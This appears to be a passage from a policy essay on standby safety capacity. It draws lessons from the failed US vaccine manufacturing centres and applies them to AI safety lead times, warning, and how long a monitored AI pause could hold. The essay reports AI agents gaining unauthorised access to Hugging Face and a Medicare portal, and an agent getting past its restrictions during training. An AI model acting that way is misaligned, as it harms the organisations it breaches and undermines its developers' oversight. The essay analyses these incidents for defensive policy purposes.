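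Ahuja and colleagues also argue that a government can spend less by taking on the risk of failure itself than by paying only for successful vaccines. Suppose two companies would each have to spend $100 million on a factory, and that one vaccine has a 20 percent chance of success and the other 80 percent. A government that pays only for success must promise the first company $500 million to make investing worthwhile. If it can't tell the companies apart, it must promise both the same amount, and its expected bill is $500 million. Reimbursing both factories at the start would cost $200 million. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues recommend reimbursing somewhat less than the full cost and paying the rest on success, so that companies with no realistic chance don't take part and the others have a reason to hurry.

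They also argue that it is easier to write a contract for installing capacity than for producing a successful vaccine by a set date, because nobody controls the result of a trial. The American centres were a test of that claim.

### Three centres with almost no work

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the virus spread through the American population before vaccines were widely available. In response, the Department of Health and Human Services created the Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing in 2012. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers their history.

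The department hired Texas A&M University and two companies, Emergent and Novartis. (CSL Seqirus later took over the Novartis site.) Each centre was meant to be able to produce at least 50 million doses of vaccine within four months of an influenza pandemic. Between emergencies, the centres would train workers and help other developers make drugs and vaccines. The government spent about $400 million setting them up, mostly on buildings and equipment, and the operators contributed another $205 million.

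Before COVID-19 the government gave the centres only six small orders, worth $33 million in total and mainly for trial batches. CSL Seqirus received none and left the programme in 2018. An internal review that year found that two of the centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent.

Officials told GAO that keeping one such facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. The government was spending about $4 million a year on orders for all three. BARDA, the agency in charge, sought money for upkeep, but the department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 did not include it. BARDA avoided formally declaring the centres ready to provide services, because it would then have owed them fees it couldn't pay.

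Manufacturers who might have filled the gap as private customers feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and they were wary of factories with no record of making approved products. Without customers, the centres could not acquire that record. BARDA also found it hard to judge from inspections what a factory could do when it wasn't making anything.

When COVID-19 came, the government paid almost $780 million to reserve capacity at the two remaining centres. The centres had to recruit staff and set up quality controls while the country waited for vaccine, and neither could produce it reliably on a national scale.

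### What went wrong in Baltimore

Emergent's Baltimore plant was making ingredients for both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines, and in March 2021 the public learned that it had contaminated one with the other. According to FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows*, the company told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the contamination affected 15 million doses. Emergent halted production from April to July, and in November the company and BARDA agreed to end the contract.

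The total losses were far larger. In May 2022, a staff report for the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and a second committee found that nearly 400 million doses were wasted. *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds* (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022) explains that this is the number of doses the discarded key ingredient could have supplied. Three months later, the subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million, more than ten times what each centre was meant to produce in four months.

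BARDA officials blamed the lack of regular work, which had left the centres without experienced staff or tested quality systems. Congressional investigators put more of the blame on Emergent. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2021) cited a June 2020 inspection that found the plant's plan for controlling contamination inadequate. Investigators also concluded that the company had hidden evidence of quality problems before an FDA visit in February 2021.

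Neither account comes from a neutral party. BARDA had reason to blame its budget, and Democratic committee staff were investigating a contract awarded under a Republican president. Still, the two accounts are compatible. The Associated Press's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* reports that the investigators also found inexperienced staff and high turnover.

Idleness can't be the whole explanation, because Emergent had received five of the six earlier orders and nearly all of the money. It had more practice than the other centres, but that practice was in making small batches, which BARDA officials said did not necessarily prepare a factory for commercial production. GAO describes poor record-keeping by the main subcontractor at the Texas centre, but no losses there comparable to Baltimore's. More orders might have given Emergent better staff and procedures, but somebody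 would still have had to act on the inspectors' warnings.

The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found in its *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* that the government had continued to pay Emergent millions while the company was destroying doses, and that top executives received large bonuses. This exposes a weakness in the argument for paying for capacity, because a government can easily check that a production line exists, but not that it will make clean vaccine at full speed.

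### How idle factories change the calculation

Glennerster and colleagues mention Emergent's failure and say that contracts must guarantee working, up-to-date capacity. They suggest encouraging factory owners to make other vaccines between pandemics. They assume in their model that renting out the factories recovers 70 percent of the cost of building and maintaining them. The American centres recovered far less, as two were idle and one was used at 7 percent of capacity.

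Upkeep may also cost more than Glennerster and colleagues assume, which is about 8 percent of the construction cost a year. The government and Texas A&M put $289 million into the Texas centre, including a new building, so upkeep of $30 million to $60 million a year would be about 10 to 21 percent of the initial cost.

The table uses their formula to recalculate the result with less favourable assumptions. The last column treats the programme as a gamble that either works as planned or adds nothing, and gives the chance of working at which it breaks even. (Amounts are present values in billions of dollars.)

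| Yearly upkeep and rental income | Extra cost compared with waiting | Net gain if the factories work | Chance of working needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent upkeep, 70 percent of costs recovered | 35 | 504 | 8% |
| 8 percent upkeep, nothing recovered | 138 | 401 | 27% |
| 20 percent upkeep, nothing recovered | 268 | 271 | 50% |

If the factories work, preparing is better than waiting in every row. At the original costs, preparing is worthwhile even if the programme is very unreliable, but at the costs in the last row it needs at least a 50 percent chance of success. No American centre met its production goal, so that is a demanding requirement for a programme run the same way.

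Reliability matters just as much in the earlier hypothetical example of standby safety capacity. Paying 2 for the slow first stage and waiting for a warning was worth 12. If the finished capacity had only an even chance of working, the plan would be worth about 4. The funder should be willing to pay up to about 8 for upkeep and practice that made the capacity reliable, which is four times the cost of the first stage. The American government instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars on construction and very little on keeping the centres in practice.

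### Whether the money lasts

The centres lost their funding in the years before a pandemic, when nobody needed them. Interest also faded quickly afterwards. At their peak, manufacturers made 580 million doses a month of mRNA vaccine, the type that companies can adapt most easily to a new virus. Covering 70 percent of the world at that rate would take more than a year and a half, yet by 2022 some owners were reportedly closing production lines as demand fell. Glennerster and colleagues wanted governments to pay owners an annual fee to keep the lines open.

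In 2018 the British government announced funding for a Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, a non-profit facility at Harwell in Oxfordshire. This was more than a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, but not early enough for the centre to be ready when it began. Ministers then added money to speed up construction, but the centre had still not opened when Catalent, an American contract manufacturer, bought it in April 2022.

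In the United States, BARDA planned to replace the failed centres with a partnership called BioMaP. BARDA hoped to attract large manufacturers whose ordinary business would keep their workers in practice. But in early 2023 GAO found that the partnership had no dedicated funding. BARDA had reported the previous year that it had only half the contracting staff it needed. Officials at one of the original centres warned that without regular orders the new network would exist mainly on paper.

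Government support for mRNA vaccines then weakened. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled an award to Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza. In August it announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, a judgement many vaccine researchers rejected. These projects were for developing vaccines rather than keeping factories in reserve, so they are only an indirect test of standby capacity. They show, however, that a change of government can end support for a whole technology. Glennerster and colleagues would put a third of their capacity into mRNA and spread the rest over other methods, because no single method is sure to work against every virus. Spreading the money also gives some protection against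 a political decision to abandon one method.

### Factories that could have been used

A factory that makes vaccine every week has trained staff, working equipment and procedures that inspectors can check, but it may not be available in an emergency. Very few plants that made childhood vaccines switched to COVID-19 vaccines, and health authorities might not have wanted them to. A government that wants capacity to be both practised and available has to pay for more capacity than the ordinary market needs and find enough work to keep all of it in use. The government and the manufacturer must also agree on what happens to other customers in an emergency, because uncertainty about this drove customers away from the American centres.

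A fee can keep a production line available, but experienced workers leave if they have nothing to make. A standby team for testing AI models would likewise need regular work. A realistic test of the team would have it evaluate a current model to a deadline, with outside reviewers looking for what it missed. Discussing an imaginary emergency once a year would be less realistic, like Emergent's small batches.

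These lessons come from very few cases. The three American centres belonged to one programme with one budget, so their failures are not independent, and the British centre never operated under its original plan. Auditors and congressional committees also have more reason to investigate a failure than a reserve that works. There is no standby programme with full funding and steady orders for ten years to compare these cases with, so nobody can say whether $30 million to $60 million a year would have made the American centres reliable. The military's own manufacturing centre in Florida was using an estimated 38 percent of its capacity in 2018, which officials considered far too low.

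## How long AI safety measures take and how much warning there may be

A funder who plans to wait for a warning needs to know how long safety capacity takes to build and how much warning she is likely to get. In the running example, capacity with an 18-month lead time is worth starting to build now unless the average warning lead is longer than about 35 months. The evidence for AI is patchy on lead times and worse on warning leads.

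### How long the measures take to build

Laws have the clearest dates, because a statute usually states when its duties begin. Illinois's AI audit law, signed in July 2026, does not require audits until 2028, at least 17 months later. That gap excludes the time legislators spent on the bill and any time auditors need afterwards to become good at the work.

Governments can open an institute in about the same time. By February 2025, some 15 months after the Bletchley summit, five of the seven governments that Casper and colleagues compared had one. But an opening date is a poor guide to when an institute can test a model reliably. The American vaccine centres had been open for eight years when COVID-19 arrived, and they still weren't ready.

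New tests are harder to date, since researchers rarely announce when they started work. It is easier to see how long a test stays useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, give two examples. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the best-known model scored about 43 percent. By 2023 a model scored 86 percent, close to human experts. ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles meant to resist memorization, appeared in March 2025, and about eleven months later a Google model scored roughly 85 percent. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which human researchers then checked and revised.)

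Both tests measure general ability rather than danger, but a safety test could go out of date just as fast. If a test takes a year to develop and is useful for less than a year, a funder has to keep paying for new ones. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend lasting support for teams that keep writing tests, including some tests that are refreshed every month.

The lead time for verification tools is mostly guesswork. To check that both had paused AI development, two countries would need audited data centres, reliable training records and inspectors who can count chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) discusses an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and pause in 2035. That would leave six years to prepare, but the dates come from a story about the future. Gan treats whether the tools would work as a separate question.

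### Fast and slow forecasts

The table gives forecasts as of 2026. Most come from Sarma and colleagues, and the Metaculus date is the one already used to update Cook and Corlouer's model.

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI laboratories | AGI | Within one to four years of early 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario | AGI | About 2030 |
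| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) |
| Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |
| Those who think AI needs a new technical approach | AGI | 2050s or later |

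Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The same researchers gave dates 69 years apart for when machines could do every task and when they would actually do every job. But people who share a definition, an employer and the same data also disagree, and nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI that found experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

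Some of the forecasts with the latest dates are also the oldest, since they come from the 2023 survey. Its median forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. Other forecasts have moved later, including that of Kokotajlo, who previously expected AGI around 2027.

### Why an arrival date is not a warning lead

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 estimates the time from now until AGI. The warning lead starts later, because it runs from when somebody with money or authority becomes convinced of the risk until the harm occurs, which could be before or after AGI arrives.

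How much warning a funder has depends partly on what evidence it waits for. Suppose two funders both expect a dangerous system in 2032. The first will start building safety capacity when AI can complete software projects that take a person several weeks. This happens in 2028, which gives it four years of warning. The second waits for a serious accident, which happens only three months before the catastrophe.

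The first funder's rule resembles a proposal by Sarma and colleagues that decision-makers choose observable triggers in advance, such as AI completing multi-week software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. A trigger shows when the warning lead begins, but not how long it will last. It also works only if outsiders can see that AI has reached it. The best evidence about automated research is in the laboratories' private records, and if progress inside a laboratory ran far ahead of public use, outsiders might see little of it until the developer released a product.

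A median forecast also doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. This can be estimated roughly by assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each month until it does. If the median is six years away, there is a 16 percent chance that AGI arrives within 18 months, before capacity started today would be finished. If the median is 2047, the chance is about 5 percent. Assuming a constant chance probably exaggerates the risk in the first few months. An 18-month project started today would therefore probably be finished before AGI arrives, even if the fast forecasts are right, but a funder can't be sure of that even if she believes the slow ones.

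### What can change during an 18-month build

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a system can complete on its own, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to research cited by Sarma and colleagues, this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The table compares that pace with doubling every four months, for a funder who starts building when AI can do a task that takes a person an eight-hour day.

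| Months since the funder started | Task length if it doubles every seven months | Task length if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 | 14 hours | 23 hours |
| 12 | 26 hours | 64 hours |
| 18 | 48 hours | 181 hours |

At the slower pace, AI can do just over a week's work by the time the capacity is ready. At the faster pace, it can do four and a half weeks' work, about 23 times as much as when the project began. A team that spent those 18 months preparing to supervise day-long tasks would start with tests designed for much shorter tasks than AI could do by then.

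The difference matters more to a funder who waits for a trigger. Suppose she starts building capacity when AI can complete a two-week project (80 hours of work). From a starting point of eight hours, AI reaches that point in about 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. Her capacity is ready 18 months later, when AI can do about 12 weeks of work at the slower pace and 45 weeks at the faster one.

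This arithmetic suggests that anyone whose safety measures take a long time to build should design them for AI systems several doublings of task length ahead of the current ones. They will have to guess what those systems will be like, which is a reason to spend more on adaptable staff and less on finished tests. The arithmetic cannot show when harm would occur, because task length does not measure danger and most of the evidence comes from software.

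### How long it took to notice two incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. These incidents show how long companies and governments took to notice a problem and respond, but they can't show how much warning a catastrophe would give.

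IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* gives most of the dates for the first incident, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) gives the date OpenAI said its models were responsible. The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

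| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | 9 to 13 July | 19 June |
| Somebody had noticed by | 16 July | 12 August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation or the public | 21 July | 10 September |
| Public first learned of the incident | 16 July | September |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after the last recorded activity, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. Nobody noticed the Australian incident for almost eight weeks, until OpenAI's security team found it while reviewing old records of its agents' activity. The team then took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

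The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email. Australia had already paid for the institute, but the institute could not respond until it was told, and a list of people to call would have cost very little.

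OpenAI is first known to have recorded the incident 54 days after the access, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office after 92 days. A law requiring companies to report such incidents immediately could have removed most of the 29 days that followed OpenAI's record, but it would not have shortened the first 54. Shortening that first delay would require someone to watch the agents more closely while they work.

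These figures probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that haven't been found yet. By late October OpenAI was still reviewing past activity and had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Responses that took weeks and responses still unfinished

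OpenAI itself responded quickly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August, 33 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety. After the breach, it also introduced new ways to halt dangerous tasks and set up a 24-hour response team (Inc. Russia, 2026).

On 20 September another agent got past its restrictions during training. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that training continued for two more hours, until staff stepped in. OpenAI then paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company used teams of AI agents to search for weaknesses and fixed what they found. This is some evidence that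 AI labour can shorten the engineering part of a response.

The second pause also shows that a response can't be judged by speed alone. OpenAI had strengthened its security after July, but in September it had to stop again. Outside confirmation took longer than the repairs. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

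Other responses were still unfinished at the start of December. OpenAI had announced a pilot programme to let Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. California sued the company on 16 November. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face breach was "entirely foreseeable". The courts have not yet tested the allegations. If the state wins, a judge could order the company to change its practices, but that would come much later than the company's own pauses.

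The Australian government moved quickly at first, ordering a rapid review after the Medicare portal breach. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that by early October an OpenAI executive had apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls. In November the government accepted all of the review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It also promised a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. But the government does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027, and the regulator will then have to hire staff and learn to test models. The reporting duty will therefore take at least several months, even though OpenAI and Anthropic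 had both told parliament they would welcome one.

A single company could take the quick measures with its existing staff and authority, and reverse them within weeks. The unfinished measures depend on a legislature, a court or an independent evaluator. A funder can therefore wait longer before asking a laboratory to reassign its engineers than before paying for a regulator, provided the laboratory is willing to act when asked. One company's conduct over a few months is weak evidence that others would be as willing, especially if they might lose their lead by pausing.

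### How long a verified pause can last

A pause could also give the slower measures time to catch up. But two rival countries that pause together each need enough time to respond if the other secretly resumes. Gan models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower would take 12 months to close it if the leader stopped.

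At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to discover a secret programme by the follower and restart its own. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would progress faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started after a year of pausing, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. An inspection that takes 10 months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

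Better monitoring can compensate, but only up to a point. Let m be the number of times a month that inspectors would be expected to detect an active secret programme, and w the number of months in which detection would still be useful. The chance of catching a cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating undetected. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if

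1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of pausing, and the agreement can then no longer sustain itself.

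The table gives the last month in which cooperation is possible. The delay is the time the leader needs to restart after it learns of the cheating.

| Delay before the leader restarts | Monitoring at half the cost | Monitoring at the original cost | Monitoring at twice the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 18.9 | Never |
| One month | 30.6 | 14.8 | Never |
| Two months | 25.4 | 10.9 | Never |

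A one-month delay shortens the agreement by about four months at the original cost. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia what it had found, so a delay that long is quite possible even without a diplomatic dispute. Cheaper monitoring helps much more than a quick restart, which is a reason to develop the inspection tools before a pause begins. A promise by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research would also extend the limit, from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

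Countries that are more evenly matched have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last. When he replaces the assumed risks with those of the AI Futures scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Monitoring just good enough to discourage cheating would miss 68 percent of attempts. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the same example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first once it resumed development. The more robust conclusion is that inspectors would have to work faster each year to give the same protection.

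### DeepMind's policy of deferring some risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends an "observe and mitigate" approach for most risks. A developer releases its technology in stages, watches for problems and then introduces precise safeguards. The paper rejects this approach for severe harms, meaning those large enough to significantly harm humanity, because waiting to observe one first would be too dangerous.

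DeepMind works now on severe risks that could arise from capabilities researchers can already foresee, and defers work on those that depend on capabilities they cannot yet foresee. Deferring has the usual benefits of waiting for information: later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, and safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability works.

DeepMind's current work covers deliberate misuse, AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research by working much as human researchers do. The company is deferring work on systems that edit their own internal parameters, most of the new risks that a superintelligence might bring, and "goal drift", in which a system's aims change as it learns during use.

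The policy depends on the assumption that AI abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. If so, DeepMind would see a deferred risk coming before it caused harm. But Shah and colleagues explicitly do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, because AI might speed up its own development. Faster progress would shorten the warning, a serious problem for anyone whose safety measures take a fixed time to prepare. Suppose a risk becomes foreseeable two doublings of task length before it becomes real. That gives 14 months of warning if each doubling takes seven months, eight months if each takes four, and one month if each takes two weeks. An 18-month programme started at the warning would finish too late in every case.

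Shah and colleagues respond that AI would speed up safety research too. That may be enough for technical safeguards, which they design to be "anytime", meaning developers can add them quickly to existing systems. Faster research would do much less to help pass a law or set up a new inspectorate. Shah and colleagues themselves say that governance is at least as important as the technical work, and that research with longer-term benefits also deserves funding. The deferral policy therefore suits a laboratory's research agenda better than a government's plans.

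The grounds for deferring a risk can change quickly, as goal drift shows. Shah and colleagues deferred it partly because current systems were poor at learning new skills during use, an ability they said the ARC-AGI puzzles test. By February 2026, a Google model was scoring roughly 85 percent on the harder version of the puzzles. That result should make DeepMind reconsider the deferral, though it does not prove that goal drift is now a danger. Sarma and colleagues think it is unclear whether such scores reflect real reasoning or skill at that kind of puzzle, and Shah and colleagues also had other reasons for the deferral, including limits in how current models are built. The 2025 policy does not specify a score at which the deferral would end.

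### Does preparing early cost little if AI comes late?

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for planning around early dates for transformative AI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the consequences could be severe. If governments start preparing in the 2020s and it arrives in 2050, the only apparent cost is that they paid early for evaluators, trained staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

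The argument for investing early is strongest for capacity that lasts. At the 3 percent annual loss that Cook and Corlouer assumed for safety research, about half of what researchers learn in 2026 would still be useful in 2050. If tests lose a quarter of their value each year, tests built in 2026 would keep only a thousandth of their value by 2050. A government that began with tests in 2026 would have to replace them many times before 2050, so starting early would cost far more than the first payment.

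The review also presents the case against acting early. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies, obstruct the defensive use of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending, because supporters can defend each extra dollar by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

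Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000 and has a probability of one in a thousand. The expected loss is 1,000, so a programme that costs 10 breaks even if it reduces the risk by 1 percent of its current level. Supporters could claim this for almost any programme, and then for the next one, and no one could measure whether they were right. A large possible loss is therefore not enough to justify a budget. The funder also needs some evidence that the money reduces the risk, and a comparison with other ways of spending it.

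Sarma and colleagues respond by separating measures that are useful whenever AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives at a particular time. They put technical expertise, evaluation and the tracking of AI progress in the first group, and strict near-term safety requirements in the second. For evaluation, they accept that being caught unprepared would be substantially worse than building capacity too soon. They don't quantify either harm, but the distinction is sensible, because a government can redirect evaluators more easily than it can undo the effects of a bad rule.

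Comparisons of AI timelines usually contrast the 2030s with 2050 and leave out the possibility that advanced AI arrives almost at once. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the investments they discuss would not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. An 18-month programme is wasted if the harm it is meant to prevent arrives in 12 months. Someone who takes very short timelines seriously has reason to spend part of the budget on measures that work within weeks, such as faster detection, a tested list of contacts and clear authority to stop a training run.
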